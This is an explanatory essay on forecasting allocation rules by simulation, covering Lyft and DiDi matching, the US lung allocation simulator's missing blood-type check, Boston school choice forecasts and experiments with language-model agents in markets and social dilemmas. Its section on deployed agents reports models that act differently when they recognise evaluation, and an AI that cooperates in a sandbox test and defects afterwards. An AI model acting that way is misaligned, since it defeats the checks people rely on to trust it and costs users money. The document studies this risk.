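These studies show that simulation can find useful rules, but not how accurately it forecasts the gain, because none of them gives both a simulated and a live figure for the same outcome. ByteDance's screening model ranked policies in an order consistent with the live results, which helps with choosing a policy but not with setting a budget.

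*UserArena* (2026) compares simulated shoppers with real ones, using two ranking policies that a real platform had tested live. Each simulator received the same products and 5,000 users for each policy. The best simulator predicted 71% of the real difference in click rates between the policies. Other simulators built for the task predicted between 2% and 30%, and an untuned language model predicted 0.4%. For a real improvement of 5%, the best simulator would forecast about 3.6% and the untuned model 0.02%. A company would probably dismiss a forecast of 0.02% as noise.

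These simulators underestimated the gain, whereas the optimiser in the driver-bonus example chose a bonus whose gain the simulator had overestimated. Such errors may lead a company to reject a good rule or adopt a bad one. *SimGym* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting strong agreement between the behaviour of simulated and real shoppers across 50 changes to online shops. But the changes came from a curated set on one platform, and the study measured how often people added products to their carts. Neither study tested payments.

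The published live gains are also probably larger than typical ones, because firms tend to publish successes. A company whose simulated pricing rule lost money has little reason to tell its competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often a rule that does well in simulation fails with customers.

### When learning on real users is affordable

The ride-hailing company Lyft used an algorithm that learned while matching real drivers with passengers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that estimates how much a driver can expect to earn from each place and time onwards. Suppose it estimates $225 for a driver in Oakland, then gives her a $45 trip to San Francisco, where she can expect another $200. If we ignore the small discount for future earnings, these add up to $245, so the system slightly raises its estimate for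 Oakland. It uses the new estimate in the next round of matches, a few seconds later.

Lyft gives up little by learning this way because it has to match drivers and passengers anyway. It learns quickly from each match, and a slightly worse match usually delays someone by a few minutes. The company also makes hundreds of millions of matches a year, so even small improvements are valuable.

Lyft measured the benefit by switching the new system on and off in every region for weeks. It could not divide its users into two groups, because a better match for one group would change which drivers were available to the other. The market took two or three hours to settle after each switch, so each period had to last more than four hours. The new system reduced the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver by 13%, and Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

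DiDi has also used live learning for matching. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that it raised total driver income by over 1.3% in live tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the reliably measured gains were only about 1% because DiDi's existing matching system was already strong. Even with live learning, DiDi's researchers used a simulator to tune their system, and Azagirre and colleagues list realistic simulators among the things their project needed.

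Learning from live experiments is harder with payments. Zhao and colleagues rejected live learning for ByteDance's bonuses because every experiment costs money and an unfinished policy could annoy users. The full response can also take much longer to appear. Lyft's market settled within hours of a change in matching, but the Uber drivers in Hall and colleagues' study took about eight weeks to adjust to new fares.

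## Organ and school allocation forecasts checked after the rules changed

Companies rarely publish their forecasts alongside the results, but forecasts about public rules can sometimes be checked. Before the United States changes how it allocates donated organs, officials usually ask for a simulation, which researchers can later compare with national records. Two economists had a similar opportunity when Boston's school district changed which schools families could apply to. In both cases, people wrote a handful of candidate rules and compared them in a simulator. They were therefore less likely to pick a rule because the simulator overrated it than if an algorithm had searched thousands of rules for the highest forecast.

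### How a transplant simulator works

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the US rules for allocating organs. When a donor's lungs become available, the OPTN's computer system ranks the patients on the waiting list and offers the lungs to their hospitals in that order, moving to the next patient if a hospital declines. The ranking rule is the mechanism, and a simulator has to predict which offers hospitals will accept.

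The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) developed the Thoracic Simulated Allocation Model (TSAM) for hearts and lungs. *Validating thoracic simulated allocation model predictions for impact of broader geographic sharing* (Lehr, Skeans and Valapour, 2020) describes how it works. TSAM takes real patients and donors from past records and ranks the patients for each donor under the rule being tested. It then makes offers down the list, using a statistical model fitted to past offers to determine whether each one is accepted. A patient whose hospital accepts counts as transplanted and is given a predicted date of death. Patients who never receive an organ may die waiting. SRTR normally runs each rule ten times with the same patients and donors, shuffling the order of the donors.

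The acceptance model is a virtual player with one decision to make. In MoLAPS, a newer lung simulator from Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, it is a logistic regression, which has the general form

*p*(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)])

where the *x* values describe the offer and past decisions determine the β values. Suppose the hospitals of the first three patients on a list would accept a pair of lungs with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The first patient gets the lungs 20% of the time, the second 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% and the third 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28%. If a new rule swaps the first and third patients, the patient now at the top gets them 50% of the time and the one now in third place only 7%. The simulator repeats this calculation for thousands of donors. It assumes that each hospital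 would respond to a given offer as it did before, even if the new rule meant that a better offer was likely to arrive next week.

Allocation rules can also be designed by algorithm. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* (Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan, 2022) used one to set how widely livers from each area should be shared, so that the area with the fewest livers per patient had as many as possible. The paper then tested the resulting rule in SRTR's liver simulator. Average annual deaths were 3,568, compared with 3,745 under the rule in force until 2020, and livers travelled an average of 258 nautical miles instead of 199. The algorithm used counts of livers and patients rather than the simulator's forecasts, so it could not exploit the simulator's errors, but the reduction in deaths has still only been simulated.

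### The 2017 lung change

Until late 2017, lungs went first to patients in the donor's local service area. These areas varied in size, and their boundaries were historical accidents. That November, Miriam Holman, a patient in New York, sued the federal health department. Akshat and colleagues recount that lungs from a donor in New Jersey, less than four miles away, had to be offered to every patient waiting in the New Jersey area before Holman, even if those patients were much less ill. After a court order, OPTN replaced the service areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital.

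SRTR had used TSAM to forecast the effects of the rule change. Lehr and colleagues compared the forecasts for adults with records from the year before the change and the year after.

| Per 100 years of patients' waiting time | Forecast under old rule | Forecast under new rule | Real, year before | Real, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 137.5 | 137.0 | 206.9 | 202.5 |
| Deaths while waiting | 13.6 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 16.7 |

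An earlier comparison, *Simulation vs. Reality* (Skeans, Pyke and colleagues, 2019), covered the first eight months and found much the same gap, with 202 transplants against a forecast of 140.

The forecast levels were far too low mainly because TSAM used records of patients and donors from 2009 to 2011. The number of lung donors grew by 41% between 2011 and 2018. The real patients were also older, with 31% aged 65 or over, compared with 18% in TSAM. SRTR had no time to update the records before the court's deadline.

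Lehr and colleagues argue that TSAM should be judged on relative changes, which its builders designed it to predict. Applying its forecast change of −0.4% to the real rate of 206.9 gives 206.1, which is within 2% of the result. But this is an easy test to pass, because a forecast of no change would have been about as accurate.

TSAM did worse where it forecast a change. It predicted more transplants for patients with scarring diseases of the lung and fewer for those with obstructive diseases such as emphysema, but neither shift happened. It also predicted no change at the smallest hospitals, where transplant rates fell. Its forecast for urgent patients is harder to judge. Lehr and colleagues count it as a miss, but the transplant rate among the most urgent patients rose by 11%, compared with a forecast of 15%. There were too few of these patients to tell a rise of that size from chance. On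 this evidence, officials could use TSAM as a warning of a large national effect but could not rely on it to predict who would gain or lose.

### The 2023 lung score

On March 9, 2023, OPTN replaced the circle with a single score out of 100. A patient can get up to 25 points for urgency, 25 for expected survival after a transplant, 25 for being a child or a past organ donor, 15 for biological traits that make a match hard to find, and 10 for being easy to reach from the donor's hospital. Under the old rule, a patient just inside the circle came before a sicker one just outside it. The new score counts distance along with the other factors, so a very urgent patient can outrank a closer one.

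Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, tested six versions of the score in TSAM with patients from 2018 and 2019. The versions differed in the weight they gave to distance and to urgency relative to survival after transplant. All six reduced deaths on the waiting list, and the version that OPTN adopted cut them from 435 to 260 over two simulated years. All six also raised the share of transplants that went to patients with type O blood, from 45.6% to just over 51%.

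Type O patients were a particular concern because they can receive lungs only from type O donors, while patients of every other blood type can receive type O lungs as well as lungs of their own type. The old rule generally offered lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type, which kept most type O lungs for type O patients. The new score dropped this preference and gave harder-to-match patients extra points instead.

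Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, explains how OPTN's lung committee calculated these points. If *x* is the proportion of donors whose blood type rules them out for a patient, the original points come to

5 × (100ˣ − 1) / 99

The steep curve gives most of the points to patients who are incompatible with nearly all donors. The committee used the same curve for height and antibodies. But about half of all donors have type O blood, so *x* is only 0.5 for type O patients, and they received 0.455 of the 5 available points. Type A patients received 0.0455, so a type A patient needed only 0.41 more points from the rest of the score to rank above a type O patient for a type O lung.

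The committee considered giving blood type more weight. It decided against this because TSAM forecast that type O patients would gain under every version of the score, so extra points might have put other patients at a disadvantage. The committee did add transplants by blood type to the list of results it would monitor.

Three months later, the monitoring showed the opposite of the forecast. Transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type had risen. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. The median wait for type O patients grew, and their cases were more urgent than other patients' by the time they received a transplant.

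### A missing blood-type check

SRTR's staff found that the simulation had allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Simulated type O patients could therefore receive type A lungs, which would be dangerous in reality, and they had a small bonus when competing for any donor's lungs. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list, so without a biological barrier they should receive roughly half of the lungs, plus a little more for the bonus. TSAM's forecast of 51% fits this explanation.

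The forecast got the direction of the effect wrong because of how the program represented eligibility. This explains the error without assuming that hospitals behaved unexpectedly or that the patient records were faulty. The real allocation system screened out incompatible donors correctly, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, a notice from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network. The fault in the simulation therefore did not cause any patient to receive the wrong lungs. Why the simulation lacked the check is not public. The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reports that OPTN refused to release its analysis of the causes, saying that confidentiality encourages candour.

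Comparing TSAM with existing data would not have caught the error. Under the old rule, it gave type O patients 45.6% of transplants, close to the real figure. This is probably because the old rule sorted patients into categories such as "identical blood type, within 250 nautical miles", which largely kept lungs from going to incompatible patients. The new score put everyone on one list, so a separate compatibility check became essential. The simulator in the driver-bonus example could likewise look accurate under the old rule and fail under the new one.

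Simple arithmetic might have exposed the error in the forecast that type O patients would receive 51% of transplants. OPTN had counted type O donors to set the blood-type points, and they made up half of the donors in 2019. Type O patients would therefore have needed almost every type O lung to reach 51%. They had not received that many even under a rule that favoured them, and the new rule let everyone else compete for the same lungs.

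Outsiders had little chance of finding the fault in the code because, as Shin and colleagues note, SRTR distributed TSAM to the public as a black box that users could run but not easily alter. SRTR now uses a different simulator, OASim, and describes its quality checks in Pyke, Weaver and Wood (2024), *SRTR Simulation Study Process Overview*.

The rest of the 2023 forecast held up better. Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, found that the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29% in the first year. TSAM had predicted a 40% fall in deaths for the adopted version, so officials who looked only at total deaths would have thought the simulation broadly right. The observed and predicted measures differ slightly, however. Some of the improvement may also have come from a larger supply of lungs, since the transplant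 rate rose by 16% while TSAM had forecast a decline.

### Changing the score

OPTN changed the blood-type points on September 27, 2023, after a public comment period of two weeks. The new formula is

5 × (25^(*x*/0.5002) − 1) / 24

Dividing by 0.5002, the proportion of donors incompatible with type O patients, puts those patients at the top of the scale. The gentler curve gives more to type B patients, who are incompatible with 38% of donors.

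| Blood type | Incompatible donors | Original points | New points |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 38% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 14% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A type A patient now needed 4.7 more points from the rest of the score to overtake a type O patient.

The committee checked the new points in two ways. A team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran them through an older version of TSAM in which it had corrected the blood-type error. SRTR took real patient lists from the previous four months, reordered them under the new points and assumed that a hospital would accept the lungs at the same position as before. If the seventh patient on the original list had received the lungs, the seventh on the reordered list received them too. This method is crude, since the new seventh patient's hospital might have declined the lungs, but it uses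 recent lists and relies on different assumptions from TSAM's. Both methods indicated that type O patients would no longer have to become so ill before receiving a transplant.

The change raised the transplant rate for type O patients, as intended. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared the six and a half months before and after the change. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the type O rate was 29% higher, with a plausible range of 13% to 47%, but it was still the lowest of any blood type. Weiss and Hawkins found that it had returned to roughly its level before the new score was introduced, so the change reversed type O patients' loss but did not produce the gain that TSAM had predicted.

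Estimates of the harm vary. OPTN put the shortfall at about 35 transplants for type O patients in the first three months. The Chicago Tribune reports that a University of Colorado team calculated 138 for the whole episode. Lyden and colleagues estimated that if the new points had applied from the start, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and patients with types A and B about 58 fewer. Total deaths on the waiting list would have stayed at about 105, with four or five fewer among type O patients and about as many more among the others. Their transplant estimate is lower than the Colorado team's partly because they compared the original score with the repaired one, which leaves out any disadvantage that remains after the repair.

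When the supply of lungs is fixed, a faulty allocation rule can shift harm from one group to another without changing the total. A designer who aimed only to minimise deaths would have had no reason to prefer the repaired score.

### COMET-Lung and synthetic patients

Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University built a newer simulator, COMET-Lung, and described it in the *Journal of Heart and Lung Transplantation* after the error had come to light. Johnie Rose is the paper's first author, and Maryam Valapour, who had led the published TSAM forecast, is its corresponding author. Cleveland Clinic's *New Transplant Simulation Model Framework Addresses Limitations of Current Models* summarises the results. The table shows type O patients' share of transplants in the six months before and after the 2023 change, except that TSAM's figures come from its earlier forecast.

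| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TSAM | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| COMET-Lung | 45.1% | 37.1% |
| Real patients | 46.5% | 39.0% |

Each simulated day, COMET-Lung creates new donors and patients, offers the lungs, and updates who has accepted an organ, left the waiting list or died. Each patient belongs to a particular hospital, so the simulator can represent differences in how readily hospitals accept offers.

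The program generates synthetic patients from probabilities instead of copying old records. *Creating synthetic populations in transplantation* (Gunsalus, Rose and colleagues, 2024) describes two models used to do this. The first estimates how many donors each hospital produces and how many patients each transplant centre adds to the list. The second, a Bayesian network, generates the traits of donors and patients in sequence, with the probabilities for each trait depending on earlier ones. For example, a patient's diagnosis affects her likely age, and both affect how much breathing support she probably needs. The network covers 10 traits for donors and 36 for patients.

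Generating a future waiting list from recent trends addresses the problem that made TSAM's forecast levels inaccurate in 2017. New drugs have greatly improved lung function in many people with cystic fibrosis, so fewer of them now need a transplant. Gunsalus and colleagues extended recent trends to 2027 and generated a waiting list with 70% fewer patients in the diagnostic group that includes cystic fibrosis. Replaying records from 2015 to 2020 would have kept those patients on the list.

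COMET-Lung's match with the 2023 results is encouraging, but its creators already knew those results when they published it. They had fitted the synthetic patients and donors to records that ended in 2021, so the populations did not contain the outcome. The match is also weak evidence that COMET-Lung predicts hospitals' decisions better than TSAM did, because any simulator that kept type A lungs away from type O patients would have had a good chance of predicting a fall. COMET-Lung differs from TSAM in its patients and structure as well as its blood-type check, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

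Across 1,000 simulations of 2018 and 2019, COMET-Lung came close to the actual transplant and death rates. It was less accurate about how far lungs traveled, predicting a median of 202 nautical miles when the actual median was 165. That error would matter to an official deciding how many points to give for distance.

### When priority depends on treatment

A simulator that models biology correctly can still make wrong forecasts when hospitals change how they treat patients. The best-known example involves the US rules for allocating donor hearts. Since October 2018, these rules have sorted adult patients into six levels of urgency instead of three, based partly on their treatment. A patient on a temporary heart pump, such as a balloon inserted into the main artery, can qualify for the second most urgent level, while a stable patient with a long-term implanted pump usually qualifies only for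 the fourth. After the change, hospitals used temporary pumps much more often in patients waiting for a heart, and a smaller share of transplant recipients had long-term implanted pumps.

A simulator that replays old records would miss changes in how hospitals treat patients, because each patient keeps the treatment she received under the old rule. Suppose 100 patients are waiting for 30 hearts, and 20 of them have temporary pumps. If the new rule gives those 20 priority, the simulator forecasts that all of them will receive hearts and that 10 hearts will remain for the other patients. But if hospitals respond by giving 40 more patients temporary pumps, 60 patients with priority compete for the 30 hearts. Only half of them receive one, and none remain for patients without pumps. Generating synthetic patients does not solve the problem unless the probability of each treatment also changes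 with the rule.

This can happen even if doctors aren't gaming the system. If patients with implanted pumps now wait longer, a temporary pump and a quick transplant may be the better treatment. Either way, the level no longer identifies the same kind of patient. Lung scores carry a similar risk because the urgency formula includes whether a patient is on a ventilator.

Hospitals can also ask for an exception when they think a patient's lung score is too low. Weiss and Hawkins report that patient registrations with such a request rose from 169 in the year before the 2023 score to 307 in the year after. Monthly requests fell after OPTN changed the blood-type points. This suggests that some hospitals had been using exceptions to make up for the original score's treatment of type O patients, though other reasons are possible.

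The organisations that place organs may depart from the ranking. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* reports that more lungs went to patients out of turn after the 2023 score was introduced. In response, OPTN's board voted in November 2025 to raise the weight on distance from 10% to 15%, hoping that simpler logistics would improve compliance. The change took effect in May 2026. In a public comment on the same page, Nicholas Wood, who co-wrote SRTR's account of its simulation process, objects that HRSA has not published the figures for lungs and that out-of-turn placements across all organs had already fallen substantially.

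Valapour and colleagues had included a 15% weight on distance among their six versions. In TSAM it resulted in 269 deaths over two years, compared with 260 at 10%, when urgency and later survival had equal weight. The increase is small, but the simulation offered organs strictly in order, so it could not test whether a larger weight on distance would make people follow the order more often. It also contained the blood-type error. Patient groups complained that the board had relied on minimal modelling and planned to catch problems afterwards. More modelling of the usual kind would have helped to identify who might lose from the change, but not to show whether compliance would improve. Shin and colleagues suggest that their simulator could compare offers made in order with other ways of placing organs, which would require a model of when people bypass the list.

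### Boston's school choice forecasts

Boston uses families' rankings of schools to assign many pupils. In 2013, the city considered several plans that differed in which schools each family could rank. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work* recounts that the mayor and the school district asked for forecasts, which the economists Parag Pathak and Peng Shi supplied. The city then adopted a plan that significantly changed the options for thousands of applicants.

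Pathak and Shi used discrete choice models, which estimate how much people value different features of an option from the choices they have made. In a simple version, the value of school *j* to a family is

*V*ⱼ = quality of school *j* − β × distance to school *j*

and the probability that the family ranks it first is

exp(*V*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*V*ₖ)

where the sum runs over all the schools open to that family. Suppose exp(*V*) is 5 for the first school, 3 for the second and 2 for the third. The family ranks them first with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If a new plan removes the first school, the other probabilities become 60% and 40%. The model can therefore make a forecast for a menu of schools that no family has yet faced, provided that families still value quality and distance as before. Running the predicted rankings through the assignment procedure then shows which pupils would go where.

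In *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, Pathak and Shi (2014) recorded updated forecasts, along with forecasts from simpler methods, in January 2014, before they could see how families would choose under the new plan. Because they published first, they could not adjust the model to fit the result or choose a weaker method for comparison afterwards. TSAM's forecasts for 2023 also came before the outcome, but COMET-Lung's comparison did not.

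Pathak and Shi (2021) report in *How well do structural demand models work* that the choice models did not consistently beat a much simpler heuristic. The models took a list of applicants and their characteristics as given, and most of the disappointing performance came from errors in predicting who would apply. When given the correct characteristics, the models consistently did better than the heuristic.

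Suppose, for example, that a model correctly predicts that 60% of families in a neighbourhood will rank the nearest school first, and the district expects 100 families to apply. The forecast is 60 first choices. If 140 families apply, the school gets 84, so the forecast is badly wrong even though the model predicted the share correctly. If only 80 apply, the school gets 48, and a cruder method that predicted 50% of the expected 100 families would look better by luck.

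Pathak and Shi then refitted the models to choices made under the new plan. If the reform had changed what families valued, the refitted models should have predicted those choices much better than the old ones, but they did not do significantly better. This is direct evidence that behaviour fitted under old rules can persist under new ones. In HCMD-zero's redistribution game, by contrast, models of the players became less accurate as the rule changed.

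The kind of change probably explains much of the difference. Boston's reform changed which schools families could choose from, but not their preference for good schools nearby. Since 2005, the city had also used an assignment method that gives families little reason to misstate their preferences, so they did not need a new strategy. In the redistribution game, the best contribution depended on the rule and on how the other players responded to it. A hospital deciding whether to put a patient on a temporary heart pump is in a situation closer to the game, because the value of the treatment depends partly on the priority it gives the patient and on how many other hospitals make the same choice.

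## When the participants are AI agents

Simulated taxpayers, couriers and hospitals may behave differently from real ones. AI agents now also buy, sell and negotiate for their users. If a platform's participants are such agents, its designer may be able to run the same agents in advance. This seems to remove the fidelity problem, because a copy of a trading agent is the participant itself rather than a language-model persona guessing what a person would do. The designer can also test the copy under a rule that nobody has tried, without needing records of past behaviour.

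Designers also have good reason to run such tests, because rules that work for people may not work for language models. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic double-auction experiments, in which buyers and sellers both propose prices. Markets of language models approached the equilibrium price more slowly than markets of people, or never reached it, and behaviour varied widely between model families. Theory is still of some use, since *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports results closer to the designer's intent under matching rules that give participants no reason to misstate their preferences.

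### Paying to simulate another player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to find out what another will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a firm's AI manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and the firm share equally. If it defects, the firm takes all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox first. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

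| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts the firm | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then trusts only if the AI will cooperate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, the firm does better by defecting whenever Alice trusts it, so she walks out and both get nothing. Simulation doesn't make the firm completely honest, because if the AI always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, which would tempt the firm to defect.

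In the new equilibrium, the AI defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. Cooperating earns the firm $25,000. Defecting earns it $150,000, but only in the one case in six when Alice doesn't simulate, so it also averages $25,000. Alice expects $16,250 whether she simulates or trusts blindly. Trust is now rational, and both sides are better off, although the equilibrium in which Alice walks out still exists.

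Lowering the price of simulation makes the firm more honest without making Alice check more often. When simulation costs $2,000, she still simulates five times out of six, but the AI defects only 2% of the time and her expected payoff is $22,500. When it costs more than $20,000, the equilibrium with simulation disappears.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps both players in a broad class of trust games. In other games it can help one player at the other's expense, or harm both if cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private.

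The example also assumes that the simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a simulated copy may show only how often the AI cooperates. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg et al., 2025) shows that this randomness removes the benefit of simulating in a simple trust game. With the payoffs above, trusting is worthwhile on average if the AI cooperates more than 80% of the time. A firm could therefore set its AI's cooperation rate just above 80% and still pass Alice's check. But Alice would then gain too little from trusting the AI to cover the cost of simulating it, so she would walk out without checking.

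The benefit can return if Alice has a safer option, such as an arrangement that earns less but limits what the AI can steal. The firm then has to cooperate often enough for her to prefer full trust. Randomness is less of a problem for a designer who only wants to know a rule's average result, because she can run the copies many times.

### CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ran six language models through four social dilemmas, games in which self-interest leads to a result that is worse for everyone. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. The models had instructions to maximise their own points. The researchers compared four ways of changing the games:

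- Repetition: the same players meet for many rounds and see one another's recent moves.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see records of their new partner's past games.
- Mediation: players can hand their decision to a mediator with a public plan, such as cooperating for both players if both delegate and defecting for anyone who delegates alone.
- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector has to pay her partner 2 points, she keeps only 1, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

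The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four approaches can sustain full cooperation among self-interested players if repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputation records are detailed enough. But universal defection is still an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't show which approach will work best. Running the models revealed large differences. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

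| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde highlights the scores in the middle column. They come from CoopEval's main experiment and average the results of the four dilemmas, with all six models equally common. The article mentions five games, but the scores exclude the fifth, which tests coordination. The order of repetition and mediation is uncertain because the reported margins are 0.14 and 0.08.

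Cooperation fell sharply when co-players varied. Reputation differs from repetition mainly because players get a new partner each round, and its scores were about half those of repetition or lower. Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most under repetition but the least under both versions of reputation, where Qwen3-30B, a small open model, earned the most.

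Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, this selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the score fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised the score to almost 1, so the differences between the three nearly vanished. Contracts had scored higher than mediation before selection because GPT-4o and Qwen did not consistently delegate to the mediator, which mattered less as those models became rarer. Selection also changed which models did best. In the public-goods game with contracts, Qwen came second when all models were equally common and second to last after selection.

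Tewolde cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism. The reputation systems, for example, showed agents raw histories without a shared standard for judging them. A different version could change the ranking.

### How a deployed agent can differ from its copy

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the AI cannot detect that it is in a simulation, or cannot act on the difference. If it could do both, the firm would have it cooperate in the simulation and defect outside. Alice would pay $7,000 for the simulation, see the AI cooperate, trust it and end up $107,000 poorer. Gerstgrasser and Parkes's simulated leader behaved similarly when it could distinguish practice queries from the real game.

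The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites several studies in which language models behaved differently when they recognised that they were being evaluated. It warns that this risk is especially high in simulated dilemmas that look unlike the settings where agents work. Models have probably also seen the classic games in their training data, and rewording a game can change how they play even if the payoffs stay the same. Tewolde and colleagues left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels. This makes it harder for a model to recall a textbook answer, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

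A deployed agent also has instructions, tools and memory that the platform may not be able to see. The evidence on how much instructions matter is mixed. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. But in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), where people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, who wrote the instructions often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared. The difference may be due to how people gave their instructions, since Claude interviewed each person first in Project Deal, which could have helped those less skilled at directing an agent.

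Even a simulator that copies agents exactly may not show how well a market serves people. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after short chats about what they liked to read. The agents' rankings of books matched the employees' own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the employees, not because they traded badly. A designer who measured success by what the agents believed the employees wanted would miss this shortfall.

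CoopEval found that, under a reputation mechanism, models cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds. It did not test agents with special tools or additional training.

The mix of models also changes with each release. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of CoopEval's four dilemmas, while the newer models almost always defected. A designer who had tested only GPT-4o would have underestimated how much later agents needed a mechanism. In Project Deal, where the median price was $12, sellers with Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more for the same item than sellers with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The market's rules were the same in both cases, so a change in who uses which model could by itself shift money between users. The designer can rerun her tests after every release, but she still has to guess which models people will choose.

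### Contingencies that contracts cannot distinguish

Even a perfect simulation only helps a designer choose among the rules she can write. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that in realistic settings these rules always leave some welfare unrealised. Suppose two agents maintain a website together. In most weeks a quick security check is enough, but in some weeks a thorough one would be worth the extra effort. If a contract can't distinguish the two kinds of week, it has to set the same terms for both.

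In the formal model, the contract language sorts possible states of the world into groups, and a mechanism must create the same game in every state within a group. The expected loss under mechanism *m* is

Δ(*m*) = E[*W*\*(ω) − *W*ˢ(*m*, ω)]

where *W*\*(ω) is the highest possible total payoff in state ω, and *W*ˢ(*m*, ω) is the total in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach. The theorem says that Δ(*m*) is greater than zero for every mechanism the designer can write.

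The proof relies on the strong assumption that, under every available mechanism, there is some chance of a state in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. Welfare falls short of its maximum in that state, and other states can't make up the loss because welfare can't exceed its maximum in them. The assumption therefore comes close to stating the conclusion. It would not be enough to make the weaker assumption that the best actions differ between states the contract can't distinguish, because one game can have several equilibria, including a good one for each state.

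The theorem also assumes that agents care only about their own payoffs and play an equilibrium. It does not apply if a contract can cover everything relevant, which Huang and colleagues consider unrealistic, or if the designer can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. When the theorem applies, it shows that a loss exists, but the loss could be small.

They also tested five language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma where players chose how much effort to make as well as whether to cooperate. Computer code enforced the contracts, but it could enforce only cooperation because effort was hidden. Agents told to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time but often made little effort, and scored only 39 out of 100 for efficiency. Agents told to maximise the group's total scored almost 100. Without hidden effort, the efficiency gap shrank from 60 points to 16 and was no longer statistically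 significant.

This fits the theory, but telling agents to maximise the group's total comes close to giving them the answer. Under the same contracts, agents with the baseline prompt scored 87, so much of the gap came from the instruction to be selfish. A platform usually can't choose its participants' instructions either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even one selfish agent can exploit the others and make cooperation collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before working together, much as Alice pays to inspect the firm's AI.

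Their second experiment suggests that contracts may not always do as well as they did in CoopEval. In a simulated fishery where fish stocks grew at a fixed rate, groups earned less with enforced contracts than with none, while unenforced agreements raised earnings. The models often set catch limits far below what the fishery could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds when the contract was clearly inefficient.

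### Tests in live markets

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tuned a mechanism on simulated AI agents and then checked it in a live market of agents. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market for studying questions about consumer welfare and manipulation that, according to Microsoft, researchers can't safely answer in production. Project Swap comes closest to a live check, but Anthropic ran the live market first, with real books, and then reran it dozens of times with different models and instructions. Such reruns can help explain what happened in a live market, but they don't test a forecast made beforehand.

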